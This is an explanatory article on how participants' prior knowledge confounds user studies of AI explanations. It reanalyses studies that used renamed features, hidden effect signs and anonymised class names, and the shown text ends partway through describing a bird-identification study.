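# Prior knowledge as a confound in user studies of model explanations, and renaming features to remove it

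## How people can answer questions about a model without using its explanation

Explainable AI is machine learning research that tries to make a model's outputs understandable to people. An explanation might list the features (the pieces of information the model receives) that most influenced a decision, or describe a change that would have reversed it. To test whether explanations help, researchers run user studies in which they show people a model's inputs with explanations, then ask questions about the model, such as what it will predict for a new case. They usually take a correct answer as a sign that the participant has understood the model. This inference is unsafe because participants may answer from prior knowledge, which is whatever they already believed about the domain, right or wrong, before seeing the model or its explanation.

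In income prediction, a common test task, the model receives a census record from 1994 and predicts whether the person earns more than $50,000 a year. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) includes the record of a man between 25 and 54 with a master's degree, never married, who works part-time in a clerical job for a state government. Most people would guess that he earns less than $50,000 and that the model predicts the same. They may well be right about the model, but they would have given the same answer if the explanation had been missing or wrong. An answer that comes from beliefs about the domain alone is called a prior-only answer. In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020), undergraduates correctly predicted an income model's output 70.7 percent of the time before they had seen any explanations.

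### What researchers ask, and what they show

Much of the vocabulary for these studies comes from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), which sorts evaluations by how close they are to real use. At one end, domain experts use the explanation in their real work, as when doctors diagnose patients. At the other, researchers use no human subjects and measure a formal proxy, such as the number of features an explanation mentions. Human-grounded evaluation lies between the two and has people do a simplified task. It costs less than hiring experts, allows larger samples, and suits general questions about the quality of an explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim wrote that the result should ideally depend only on that quality, whether or not the model's prediction is correct. Prior knowledge breaks this condition even when the participants are lay people,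 because someone who has never worked in a bank still has opinions about who repays a loan.

Two of the tasks Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed recur throughout the literature. In forward simulation, a person predicts the model's output for a given input, "regardless of the true output". In counterfactual simulation, the person answers a question about a change to the input. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's version, participants say what must change for the model to give a different output. Hase and Bansal instead showed participants an edited input and had them predict the new output, because that version is easier to run at scale. Both versions concern the model's output rather than the true one, and participants can easily confuse the two. The rater guidelines in *iFlip* (2026), a method for generating counterfactual texts, state that a "change in prediction" means a change in the model's label, not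 the true label.

Two forms of explanation matter most here. A feature attribution scores each feature's contribution to a prediction. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have produced a different output. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) used both in a loan-approval study. One group saw a score for each attribute of the applicant, computed with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a total among its contributors. A second group saw three counterfactuals, each an altered version of the application. Another group saw only the model's prediction, confidence and accuracy, and one group worked without AI.

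Participants in the loan study made the decision themselves, and most of them could see the model's prediction. In designs like this, researchers often report an agreement rate, the share of cases in which a participant's final answer matches a model prediction they were shown. Simulation tasks need to hide the prediction, so in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) the researchers withheld the AI's classification during the test to keep participants from reading off the answer. Participants can still answer some questions without using the explanation. The usual check is a no-explanation baseline, a group or phase that does the same task without explanations.

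### Three routes to a prior-only answer

*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 32 papers with quantitative user studies. To test whether people understood a model, researchers had asked them, among other things, what it would output, what it would output if the input changed, which feature influenced it most, and what effect a given feature had. Prior knowledge can help people answer each of these questions, though the knowledge that helps is not always the same.

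A participant may know the true outcome and assume that the model is right. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) found something close to this in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*. They showed participants 89 photographs and asked which of two labels an image classifier had assigned to each. One label was always the true one. Without explanations, participants expected the classifier to choose the true label in 73 percent of trials, although it had done so for only 30 of the 89 images. Yang and colleagues interpret this as projection, meaning that people who know nothing specific about an AI system expect it to judge as they would. This habit led to many wrong answers because the researchers had picked so many of the classifier's mistakes, but it would have earned a high score with an accurate classifier.

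Participants often can't know the truth about an individual case but do know in which direction a feature usually changes the outcome. People with more education tend to earn more, and people with more debt tend to be refused loans more often. Models have usually picked up the same tendencies, because developers fit them to data from the same world in which participants formed these beliefs. This knowledge is especially useful in counterfactual simulation, where participants predict how a model's output will change when a record is edited. If the edit halves someone's working hours, participants can guess without an explanation that the predicted income will fall if it changes at all. It is harder to guess whether the change is big enough to turn a yes into a no, since that depends on the model's threshold.

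Finally, a participant can guess which feature matters most. With ten features on the screen, a random guess is right one time in ten. Someone who believes that lenders look at income first will do much better if the loan model does weigh income most heavily, even if they can't predict any particular decision. A feature attribution answers the same question, so a researcher will be tempted to credit the attribution for a correct answer.

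Prior knowledge can also mislead participants. If a model relies on an odd feature, or has learned an effect that contradicts common belief, prior knowledge leads participants to confident wrong answers, which the explanation has to overcome before it can help.

### How high a prior-only score can go

For a yes-or-no task the size of the problem follows from simple arithmetic. Let *a* be the rate at which the model is right and *h* the rate at which the participant knows the truth. Suppose the participant ignores the explanation and always answers with what he or she believes to be true. This answer matches the model's output in two situations. Both may be right, which happens at rate *ah* if their errors are independent. Or both may be wrong, at rate (1 − *a*)(1 − *h*), and since there are only two possible answers, two wrong answers are the same answer. The expected score is therefore

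*m* = *ah* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *h*).

*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) uses the same expression for the overlap expected by chance between two independent decision makers, human or machine. With a model accuracy of *a* = 0.9 and a participant accuracy of *h* = 0.95, it gives 0.855 + 0.005 = 0.86, so a participant who has learned nothing about the model "simulates" it correctly 86 percent of the time. A less well-informed participant, with *h* = 0.7, gets 0.66. Only domain knowledge accounts for the gap between them. For this model, every ten-point increase in *h* adds eight points to the score that is supposed to measure understanding of the model.

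Researchers can remedy this problem by choosing test items so that the model is right on half of them. Then *a* = 0.5, and the formula gives *m* = 0.5 whatever the value of *h*, so knowing the truth no longer helps. Hase and Bansal did this for forward simulation. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), an image study, did the same, on the grounds that any score above 50 percent reflects some understanding of the model's rules.

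That reasoning holds only if the participant's errors are independent of the model's, and there is good reason to doubt that for familiar tabular data. For example, the model and the participant may both wrongly predict that a married manager with a doctorate earned more than $50,000, and for the same reason. Suppose the items are balanced so that the model is right on half of them. A participant who is right on 90 percent of the cases the model got right, but on only 50 percent of those it got wrong, will match the model 70 percent of the time. Participants can therefore still score above chance by sharing the model's stereotypes, even though balancing removes the advantage of knowing the correct answers.

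The 70.7 percent in Hase and Bansal's study is consistent with this account but does not establish it. The figure pools forward and counterfactual tests, and before the forward test the students had studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, so some of the score may come from learning. An experiment with language models as participants gives clearer evidence. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) gave language models only a description of a text-classification task and the class names. Scores on balanced items still exceeded 0.7 on several datasets, which is possible only if the language model reproduces at least 40 percent of the classifier's errors.

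People may not behave the same way, and the overlap in errors surely varies with the task. Geirhos and colleagues found that people and image classifiers shared hardly more errors than expected by chance on line drawings and on images whose texture conflicted with their shape. The independence assumption looks reasonable for such images. Where it fails, the formula is off by a limited amount. With *a* = 0.9 and *h* = 0.95, the prior-only score must lie between 0.85 and 0.95, however much the errors overlap.

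### Belief bias

Even when people look at an argument, they may let the believability of its conclusion decide whether they accept it, which psychologists call belief bias. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (González, Rogers and Søgaard, 2021) brought this idea into the debate about explanation studies and illustrates it with two syllogisms. If all birds are animals and no animals can fly, then no birds can fly. If all cats are animals and no animals can fly, then no cats can fly. Both arguments are valid because their conclusions follow from their premises, even though the premise that no animals can fly is false. But people more often reject the argument about birds, whose conclusion is false.

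The effect can be very large. In a 1983 experiment by Jonathan Evans and colleagues, participants accepted 92 percent of valid syllogisms with a believable conclusion, such as "some addictive things are not cigarettes", but only 46 percent of valid ones with an unbelievable conclusion, such as "some cigarettes are not addictive". They accepted 8 percent of invalid syllogisms with an unbelievable conclusion and 92 percent of invalid ones with a believable conclusion, the same rate as for valid ones.

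Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018) reanalysed 22 later studies with 993 participants in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* and reached a milder conclusion. Believability generally did not affect how well people could tell valid arguments from invalid ones, but it did affect how readily they said "valid", and this effect differed with their reasoning ability. If the same holds in explanation studies, participants may be able to follow an explanation and still lean towards the answer that sounds right. The parallel is loose, because a list of feature scores is not a syllogism, but González and colleagues did find that controlling for belief bias can change which explanation method performs best.

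Time pressure makes belief bias worse. When experimenters required an answer within ten seconds, people relied more on believability and made fewer logically correct decisions. González and colleagues point out that crowd workers, who take part in many explanation studies, have a financial reason to hurry. The usual account is that a fast, intuitive process supplies the believable answer and a slower, analytic one needs time to correct it, but this may be too simple. In *When fast logic meets slow belief*, people took about 11.8 seconds to judge complex syllogisms by logic and 8.3 seconds to judge them by belief, but for simple syllogisms the difference was only about 1.5 seconds. Hurrying might therefore do less harm when an explanation is very simple than when it is complicated.

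### Why a no-explanation baseline is not enough

To account for prior knowledge, researchers can measure how well people score without explanations and subtract that from their score with explanations. Hase and Bansal had participants predict a model's outputs before and after seeing explanations. Studies need a comparison like this because a raw score of 86 percent can't show whether the explanations helped, but the comparison still leaves two problems.

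One is the ceiling. If participants already score 0.86, the best explanation imaginable can add only 14 points. In a test of 20 questions that is fewer than three questions per person, and a real improvement can easily disappear in the noise. Mayne and colleagues, who used language models as the predictors, deal with this by dividing the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

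Dividing a gain by the largest possible gain turns a rise from 0.86 to 0.90 into 0.29, and a rise from 0.50 to 0.54 into 0.08. In Mayne and colleagues' results, absolute gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points became normalised gains of 11 to 36.5 percent. The correction makes studies with different baselines easier to compare, but it also magnifies error. At a baseline of 0.86, a chance difference of two percentage points between conditions becomes 14 percent, and Mayne and colleagues warn that the measure gets noisier as the denominator shrinks. Rescaling also cannot recover information from questions that everyone answers correctly from prior knowledge.

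The other problem is that prior knowledge does not stay in the baseline. It also affects what people take from the explanation. Yang and colleagues describe the process with Bayes' rule:

*P*(*c* | *e*, *x*) ∝ *p*(*e* | *c*, *x*) · *P*(*c* | *x*).

Here *x* is the image, *c* is a label the classifier might have assigned, and *e* is the explanation, in this case a saliency map, which highlights the regions that influenced the classifier. The last term is what the participant expected before seeing the map. The middle term is how well the map matches the one the participant would have drawn to justify that label. To estimate it, Yang and colleagues had other people outline the regions they considered important. The resulting model's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.86 with participants' answers across images, and the model did better than a version that used only prior expectations.

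Prior beliefs enter this formula both as the starting point and as the standard against which people read the explanation. Even if only the starting point differs between people, subtracting it mismeasures the explanation's effect. Suppose three participants read the same explanation equally well, and it fits the correct answer three times as well as the alternative. A participant who starts at 50 percent confidence in the correct answer rises to 75 percent, a gain of 25 points. One who starts at 90 percent rises to about 96, a gain of 6 points, and one who starts at 10 percent rises to 25, a gain of 15.

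The mix of test items matters for the same reason. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, saliency maps made participants about 14 points more accurate at predicting the classifier's labels on images it got wrong, and about 3 points less accurate on images it got right. The classifier got most of the images wrong, so the average effect was a gain of 8 points. If the same two effects held in a study where the classifier was right 90 percent of the time, the average would be a loss of about one point, and a researcher who looked only at that average would conclude that the maps were useless.

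### The families of control

Researchers have therefore tried to weaken prior knowledge at its source, or at least to measure it.

- Feature renaming replaces meaningful names with neutral ones such as "feature A" and leaves the data and the model unchanged.
- Some interfaces go further and hide the direction of a feature's effect or the names of the classes, to remove residual cues, meaning anything left after a control that still lets people guess from prior knowledge.
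- A fictional domain, such as feeding aliens, moves the whole task to an invented setting in which no participant has experience.
- Researchers can choose or build a model that defies common sense, so that a participant who trusts common sense will fail.
- They can leave the model alone and select the test items, for instance by including as many of its errors as of its correct predictions.
- They can pick a task that people do poorly to begin with, although the result may be a floor instead of a ceiling: in *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants simulated text classifiers only slightly better than random guessing would, with or without explanations.
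- Or they can keep the real names and record what each participant believes about the features before the explanation appears.

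## Predicting income from "feature A" and "feature B"

Chen and colleagues, who reviewed the 32 user studies, also proved two theorems about what an explanation could teach a person with no prior knowledge. They then ran an experiment on income prediction in which some participants saw each person's education and age, while others saw the same information labeled "feature A" and "feature B".

### What an explanation can teach someone who knows nothing

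The theory starts from three functions. The task decision boundary, *f*, gives the true outcome for each input, such as whether a person really earns more than $50,000. The model decision boundary, *g*, gives the model's prediction. Model error, *z*, marks the inputs on which the two differ:

*z*(*X*) = 1 if *f*(*X*) ≠ *g*(*X*), and 0 otherwise.

People have their own approximations of all three functions, and a user study measures how accurate these are. Forward simulation tests a person's approximation of *g*. If participants see the prediction and then make the decision themselves, their accuracy depends on their approximation of *f*, and whether they follow or overrule the model reflects their beliefs about *z*. An explanation could improve one approximation without changing the others.

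The last ingredient is *H*, task-specific human intuitions, such as knowing where the prostate lies in a medical image or believing that older people reoffend less. *H* excludes general abilities, such as telling the colours in a chart apart. It corresponds closely to prior knowledge, and it can also be wrong. Chen and colleagues avoid the word "prior" because some intuitions only come to mind once a person sees the explanation.

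How much *H* contains depends on the task. In what Chen and colleagues call emulation tasks, such as recognising objects or sorting texts by topic, the model is meant to reproduce human judgement, which supplies the true labels, so people already know *f*. People don't know *f* in discovery tasks, such as predicting who will reoffend or which hotel reviews are fake. The two types are ends of a spectrum, and income prediction lies towards the discovery end.

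According to Theorem 1, when people cannot see the model's prediction, an explanation produced from the model alone can improve their understanding of what the model will output, even if they have no intuitions about the task. This is because the explanation gives them information about *g* that they lack.

Theorem 2 concerns people who can see the model's prediction. If they have no task-specific intuitions, an explanation produced from the model alone cannot improve their understanding of the true outcome or of the model's errors beyond what the prediction gives them. The explanation depends only on the model and the input, and the theorem assumes that the model has already made the best prediction it can, so the explanation can't contain information about the true outcome that the model failed to use. People without intuitions can therefore do no better than copy the prediction, and in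 a discovery task, such a person and an AI together can never outperform the AI alone.

Chen and colleagues illustrate both theorems with an alien who has to sort texts by topic but understands no human language. If the explanation highlights "basketball" in a text that the model has labelled as sports, the alien can learn that the model associates the word with sports and use this to predict the model's later labels. But the word is only a string of bits to the alien, who, unlike a human reader, would not have become suspicious if the explanation had highlighted "Tuesday" instead.

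A reader can doubt a prediction because the explanation conflicts with what they believe about a feature's relevance or mechanism. They object to relevance when the model uses a feature that should not matter, such as race when predicting reoffending. They object to mechanism when the feature matters but the model has its effect backwards, as when it predicts that someone will reoffend because of a good education. Researchers have observed people making these judgements by asking them to think aloud. Explanations can also teach people something new. One model treated the word "Chicago" as a sign of a fake hotel review, which few readers would have guessed, partly because people who invent a stay tend to name the city and leave out the street.

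Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, doubt that intuition often exposes a model's errors in practice. A model can make a wrong prediction for a credible reason. It can also make a right prediction for a bad reason, in which case a suspicious reader rejects a correct answer. In the experiments they tabulate that used feature importance on tabular data, no human-AI team did better than both the person alone and the AI alone.

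Theorem 2 also has a gap, because it treats the model's output as just a label. Some feature attributions give scores that add up to the model's underlying numerical output, which shows how close a case came to the threshold. Models tend to make more mistakes on close cases, so a reader can use the scores to judge which predictions are more likely to be wrong without knowing anything about the domain. The gap doesn't affect the income experiment, whose explanations only pointed to one of two features.

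Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove a similar result for an ideal agent who knows how every combination of features relates to the outcome. An explanation calculated from the features and the prediction gives this agent no new information. So explanations don't help in judging the outcome if the reader is an alien who can't connect the features with it, or an ideal agent who already knows every connection. They may help ordinary people, who know something about the domain but don't make full use of it.

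Renaming features moves ordinary people towards the alien's position. By Theorem 1, a study with renamed features can still test whether explanations help people predict the model's output. But by Theorem 2, explanations should not help them catch the model's mistakes, to the extent that the renaming works.

### Eight profiles and an invented AI

Chen and colleagues recruited 242 adults in the United States through Prolific, a paid-study website. The regular group of 136 people saw the real feature names, while the other 106 saw "feature A" for education and "feature B" for age. The interface had no working model behind it. Chen and colleagues made up the predictions and explanations (a Wizard-of-Oz design) so that they could control how each one related to common sense. They present the results as supporting evidence for the role of intuition and do not claim to have tested the theorems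 directly.

Participants judged whether each of eight people earned more than $50,000 a year. For each profile, they saw the AI's prediction and an explanation that named the feature behind it. Four profiles described someone aged 23 to 26 with a master's degree, and four described someone aged 46 to 49 who had only been to middle school. Each profile was high on one feature and low on the other, so participants had to decide which mattered more.

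Chen and colleagues assumed that people would bring two intuitions to this task, a relevance intuition that education matters more than age and a mechanism intuition that income rises with both. Someone with both intuitions will expect the young graduate to earn more than $50,000 and the older person to earn less. An explanation fits the relevance intuition if it names education, and the mechanism intuition if the named feature has a high value when the predicted income is high or a low value when it is low. The eight items, labelled A to H, include two for each of the four combinations.

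| Items | Prediction for the young graduate | Prediction for the older person | Feature named | Intuitions violated | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | above $50,000 | below $50,000 | education | none | 90.71% |
| C, D | below $50,000 | above $50,000 | age | relevance | 25.00% |
| E, F | below $50,000 | above $50,000 | education | mechanism | 22.14% |
| G, H | above $50,000 | below $50,000 | age | both | 83.57% |

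Items G and H are the strangest. On item G, the AI predicts a high income for the graduate, as most people would, but gives the graduate's youth as the reason.

The agreement rates in the table come from the 70 members of the regular group who held the assumed intuitions. Chen and colleagues had asked all 136 members beforehand how education and age relate to income and which of the two better predicts it, and only these 70 gave all three expected answers. Barely half the participants shared the view that looked like common sense to the researchers, which is a good reason to measure prior knowledge instead of assuming it.

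The main comparison includes all participants. On average, they agreed with the AI on 70.64 percent of the eight profiles when the features were renamed and 54.32 percent when the features had their real names, a statistically significant difference (*t* = 7.29, *p* < 0.001). Chen and colleagues conclude that people without strong intuitions about a task rely too much on AI predictions.

### How the result depends on the choice of items

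Half of the AI's predictions were designed to contradict common sense. On items A, B, G and H the prediction is the one that a person with the assumed intuitions would make unaided, and on the other four it is the opposite. Averaging the published figures for the 70 participants who held those intuitions gives

items whose prediction fits (A, B, G, H): (90.71 + 83.57) / 2 = 87.14 percent,

items whose prediction does not fit (C, D, E, F): (25.00 + 22.14) / 2 = 23.57 percent.

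Chen and colleagues do not report these two averages, but the averages explain much of the main result. These participants mostly answered from their own beliefs and agreed with the AI when its predictions happened to match. For each type of person, the AI predicts a high income twice and a low income twice, so participants who ignore the AI and always give the same answer for the same type of person will agree with it on exactly half the items, whatever they believe about education and age. The regular group's overall rate of 54.32 percent was only about four points higher.

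With a different mix of items, the regular group would have had a different agreement rate. Working out how the comparison would have changed also requires the renamed group's results for each item. An appendix lists agreement rates of 39 to 49 percent for this group, but these figures are almost certainly standard deviations. As agreement rates, they would average 45 percent instead of the published 70.64. If 84 of 106 people agree with the AI, the standard deviation of their yes-or-no answers is 40.75 percentage points, the number printed for item A. The other seven figures match whole numbers of people equally well. The recovered counts add up to 599 agreements in 848 answers, or 70.64 percent, the published average.

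| | Real names (70 people with the assumed intuitions) | Renamed features (106 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction fits common sense (A, B, G, H) | 87% | 69% |
| Prediction contradicts common sense (C, D, E, F) | 24% | 72% |

Renaming has opposite effects in the two rows. It lowers agreement by 18 points where the prediction is plausible and raises it by 49 points where it is not. If *q* is the share of plausible predictions, the expected agreement rates are

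real names: 87.1*q* + 23.6(1 − *q*),

renamed features: 69.1*q* + 72.2(1 − *q*).

The two agreement rates are equal when *q* is about 0.73. Chen and colleagues used *q* = 0.5, where renaming raises agreement. If 90 percent of the predictions were plausible (*q* = 0.9), the same participants would agree with the AI about 81 percent of the time with real names and 69 percent with renamed features. The researcher would then report that renaming makes people rely on AI less.

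This calculation is rough because it compares 70 people selected for their beliefs with 106 whose beliefs nobody recorded. It also assumes that people would treat each item the same way in a different mix, which is probably wrong, since someone who finds the AI sensible nine times out of ten is likely to give it more credit the tenth time. Still, models trained on real data usually make far fewer absurd predictions than this invented AI. A finding that renaming raises or lowers agreement means little unless the researcher also reports how many of the model's predictions people would have expected.

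### What the new names left in place

Participants in the renamed group still knew from their instructions that they were predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000, and that about half of the people did. They also read that the AI considered education, age and many other factors, and that a neural network combined these into features A and B. The features had values between 0 and 1. A master's degree became 0.85 and a middle-school education 0.15, while ages ran from 0.07 to 0.93, so it was still obvious which values were high and which were low.

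Renaming the features still leaves participants two cues, the outcome's name and the feature values. A participant who doesn't know what feature A is may still suppose that a high value goes with a high income, particularly after reading that it was built from things like education. The recovered counts suggest that many did. The renamed group agreed with the AI 78 percent of the time when the value of the named feature matched the prediction (items A to D), and 64 percent of the time when it didn't (items E to H). The gap is more than four standard errors if we treat the answers as independent.

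The relevance intuition, however, seems to have disappeared. The renamed group agreed 70 percent of the time when the explanation named feature A and 71 percent when it named feature B. Without the words "education" and "age", they had no reason to prefer either. Chen and colleagues had expected the renaming to work mainly on relevance, and it did. The mechanism intuition survived at least in part, although it may have been only a general habit of reading bigger numbers as more income. That habit affects the answers, though it is debatable whether it counts as prior knowledge about income.

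The renamed group also paid more attention to the explanations, while people who could form their own opinion from the profile made little use of them. The cleanest test compares A and B with G and H, because the predictions are the same and only the named feature differs. With real names, agreement among the 70 participants fell from 90.71 to 83.57 percent when the explanation stopped making sense. The drop is statistically significant (*p* = 0.017) but amounts to ten answers out of 140. With renamed features, the recovered rates fell from 75 to 63 percent. The contrast between real and renamed features is stronger in the other two pairs, which also share their predictions. In those pairs, explanations changed agreement by 3 points with real names and by 15 points with renamed ones.

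Chen and colleagues point out that the much larger drops, from 90.71 percent to 25.00 and 22.14 percent, would also appear if participants had ignored the explanations, because the prediction had changed on those items. Treating these drops as the effect of bad explanations would overstate that effect many times over.

### Agreement, reliance and understanding

Participants in this experiment saw the AI's prediction on the screen, so they never had to work out what it would be. They judged a person's income, and their agreement rate shows how often they accepted the AI's prediction. Someone who overrules the AI on every implausible item may understand it better than someone who always agrees. The results therefore don't show how much renaming would lower a forward simulation score.

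A reanalysis by Guo and colleagues shows that people can rely on a model without understanding it. In an experiment on fake hotel reviews, which most people are bad at spotting, highlighting the words that had influenced the model raised participants' accuracy by 10 percentage points, while highlighting random words raised it by 7. Random highlights contain no information about the model, so something else must have caused the 7-point gain, perhaps a greater willingness to follow advice that comes with an explanation.

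Calling the renamed group's behaviour over-reliance is also questionable. Fok and Weld distinguish two standards. Under the first, people rely on an AI too much if they accept a prediction that turns out to be wrong. We can't apply this standard because Chen and colleagues report no true incomes for their constructed profiles. Under the second, people rely on an AI too much if they follow it when they could expect to do better on their own. Participants who see two anonymous numbers can expect to do little better than chance, so they should follow the AI every time as long as they believe it does better than chance. The proof of Theorem 2 uses the same strategy. The renamed group overruled the AI on 29 percent of the profiles, so by this standard they relied on it too little. They may have done so because they had read in the instructions that the AI was imperfect and that the explanations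 might help them find its mistakes.

The two groups also differed in more than the feature names. Only the regular group answered questions about education, age and income before the task. These questions may have reminded participants of their beliefs and made them more inclined to rely on those beliefs, which in this design would move their agreement rate towards 50 percent and widen the gap between the groups. Only the renamed group read that a neural network had produced the features, and some of them may have taken this as a sign of sophistication and trusted the AI more. Both differences could have increased the 16-point effect, but it is impossible to tell from the data by how much. A third group that saw the real names but skipped the questions would have isolated the effect of the questions.

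## Interfaces that hide feature names, effect signs or class names

In Chen and colleagues' income study, people who saw only "feature A" could still read its value and guess that a high number went with a high income. An interface can remove that cue by also hiding the values and the direction of each effect. Plumb, Al-Shedivat and colleagues did this in a house-price study in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (2019). Participants pressed buttons to change a predicted price and never learned which features they were changing.

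### Raising a house price with unnamed buttons

The explanations came from LIME, a widely used method that explains one prediction at a time. It fits a linear function to the model's behaviour near a given input, and each feature's coefficient estimates how much the prediction would change if that feature changed. The estimates are poor if the model's output does not follow a straight line there. Plumb and colleagues' method, ExpO, penalises a model during training when a linear function fits it badly. They measure the misfit as

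*F* = E[(*g*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*′))²],

where *f* is the model, *g* is the linear explanation and *x*′ is a random point near the input. On the housing data, ExpO reduced this error from 0.140 to about 0.06 and left the model's accuracy almost unchanged.

A smaller error does not guarantee that people can do more with the explanation. For the ordinary model, the error at the input itself was also 0.14, so most of the explanation's error was in the level of the prediction. Someone who wants to change a prediction can already see its level and needs to know how far it will move. *F* barely measures this because the random points lie so close to the input.

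The user study tested this more directly. Its task was a form of counterfactual simulation, based on a homeowner who wants to raise the valuation of his house. Participants had to find changes that moved a neural network's predicted price into a target range. They saw two panels, one for a model trained with ExpO and one for an ordinary model. Both panels started from the same house, and the researchers randomised which model was on which side. Each panel listed the features under neutral names such as "Item 7", with the estimated size of each one's effect on the price. Participants pressed plus on an item to try to raise the price or minus to try to lower it. The interface then moved the hidden feature in the direction the explanation implied, and participants could see how the price changed before choosing again.

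In one explanation from Plumb and colleagues' paper, the local tax rate has a coefficient of −0.27. Pressing plus on that item would lower the tax rate, but the participant would see only an item number and the size of the effect. If the explanation is wrong, the price may fall instead of rising, as it does for Item 7 in the paper's picture of the interface.

Plumb and colleagues hid the feature names and effect signs to simplify the task and remove confounders. Prior knowledge is the obvious confounder, because most people know that extra rooms make a house more expensive. In the printed example, the number of rooms has a coefficient of 0.22 in the ordinary model and 0.20 in the ExpO model. Participants who could see the names might have changed the number of rooms first in both panels and made similar progress, which would have masked a real difference between the explanations. Hiding the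 signs also meant that participants didn't have to work out that lowering a feature with a negative coefficient raises the price, a step where mistakes would have counted against the explanation.

Participants might also have learned how the models behaved as they went along, but each person did only five rounds, and the later rounds took about as many steps as the earlier ones. Any practice would have helped in both panels, since participants worked on them in the same round. Within a round, though, they could ignore the numbers and keep pressing whatever had just worked.

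### Fewer steps with the ExpO model

Plumb and colleagues recruited 60 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and kept 54 in the analysis. They counted the steps participants needed to reach the target, then asked them which panel was more useful and which better matched their expectations of how the price would change.

| | ExpO model | Ordinary model | Neither |
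|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of steps | 8.00 | 11.45 | |
| More useful (people) | 28 | 11 | 15 |
| Better matched expectations (people) | 26 | 11 | 17 |

Participants needed about 30 percent fewer steps with the ExpO model (*p* = 0.001), and the differences in usefulness (*p* = 0.012) and expectations (*p* = 0.042) were also statistically significant. Most who preferred ExpO wrote that the price had changed roughly as the explanation predicted. Many who preferred the ordinary model cared more about reaching the target quickly, and Plumb and colleagues suspect that its erratic jumps sometimes helped people reach the target by luck.

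The researchers excluded participants with extreme step counts, who took up to 400 steps when 5 to 20 was usual. These were probably bots or people clicking at random, so the exclusion is reasonable, but it can noticeably change the averages. A single round of 400 steps adds about 1.3 to the average of 300 rounds. One reviewer of *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (2020) for the machine learning conference NeurIPS praised the task's realism but would have liked the researchers to preregister their hypotheses and evaluation, meaning to commit to them before collecting data. That could have settled the cut-off in advance. Another reviewer found it unsurprising that the regularised model was easier to interpret. This is only partly fair, because ExpO's training rewards a good linear fit regardless of how many steps a person needs.

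### An agent that knows nothing about houses

Plumb and colleagues also had a simple program, which they call an algorithmic agent, do the task using only the numbers in the explanation. At each step, the agent gives item *i* the score

*s*ᵢ = −λ · | |*c*ᵢ| − |*y* − *t*| |,

where *c*ᵢ is the item's coefficient, *y* is the current prediction and *t* is the target. The item whose expected effect is closest to the remaining distance gets the highest score. The agent then chooses item *i* with probability

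exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ).

If λ is zero, the agent chooses at random. If λ is very large, it almost always takes the item with the highest score, which can trap it in a loop. Plumb and colleagues therefore tried a range of values. Suppose the price has to rise by 0.30 and three items have expected effects of 0.34, 0.11 and 0.05. With λ = 10, the agent chooses them with probabilities of about 74, 17 and 9 percent.

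The agent also needed fewer steps with the ExpO model. Since the agent has no ability to learn between rounds and no beliefs about houses, the ExpO model's advantage does not depend on these factors. But the explanations may not account for the whole advantage. The panels differed in their models as well as their explanations, and a model whose predictions change more readily would also require fewer steps.

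With the ordinary model, participants took more steps than an agent that chose items at random. They may have trusted large numbers that turned out to be wrong. But if the agent used the same buttons as the participants, its random choices still relied on the explanation, because the interface used the hidden signs to decide which way to move each feature. A baseline without the explanation would have to choose the directions at random too.

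*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) later compared people with agents that learn from examples instead of following a fixed rule. It used the participants in Hase and Bansal's forward simulation study and added new studies for two other uses of explanations. In each new study, 80 Mechanical Turk workers, 20 for each explanation setting, answered 15 test questions without feedback. A learning agent can show how much information an explanation offers to someone with no prior knowledge, but not whether people with prior knowledge will use that information.

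### Following the numbers without understanding the model

Without names or signs, participants can do well by choosing the item whose number best matches the remaining distance, just as the agent does. Even someone who finished all five rounds quickly could not have said whether the model valued extra rooms or low taxes in a house. The study therefore measures whether the displayed numbers are accurate enough to act on. Participants still knew that they were changing a price, but this was probably harmless because they could not connect it with an unnamed item.

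The homeowner in the scenario wants to know which factors influenced his valuation. He may be able to add a room, but he can't lower the local crime rate. An explanation could do very well in the anonymous test and still be of little use to him if it mostly pointed to things he can't change. The test also can't detect belief bias, which might affect which numbers he accepts. It can still rule out bad explanations, since numbers that fail to predict how the model responds would mislead him too.

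### Birds A to E

Class names can reveal as much as feature names. In *Aligning Explanations with Human Communication*, Teneggi, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked people to identify birds from lists of claims such as "yellow belly" and "black wing". If "black and white warbler" is among the options, even someone who has never seen the bird can match it to a list that mentions black and white. The researchers therefore renamed their five species Bird A to Bird E. They also worried that real names would confuse people unfamiliar with words such as "tanager".

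The lists explained an image classifier's predictions. A model called the speaker selects claims about an image, and a listener has to infer the classifier's prediction from those claims alone. Teneggi and colleagues compared three speakers. They trained the literal speaker only to select true claims, and the pragmatic speaker to select true claims that also help a listener model guess correctly. The topic speaker is a pragmatic speaker that favours claims about the head, colours and patterns, because most people may find bills, tails and body shapes harder to judge.

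In the user study, 40 people recruited through Prolific replaced the listener model. They studied a diagram of a bird's body and two photographs of each species, described each species in a sentence, and had to pass three quizzes. The researchers wrote the quiz claims themselves to avoid favouring any method. Each participant then identified 20 birds from claims alone. The claims for four birds came from each of the three speakers, a speaker that chose claims at random, and an existing method called V-IP. Guessing would be right 20 percent of the time.

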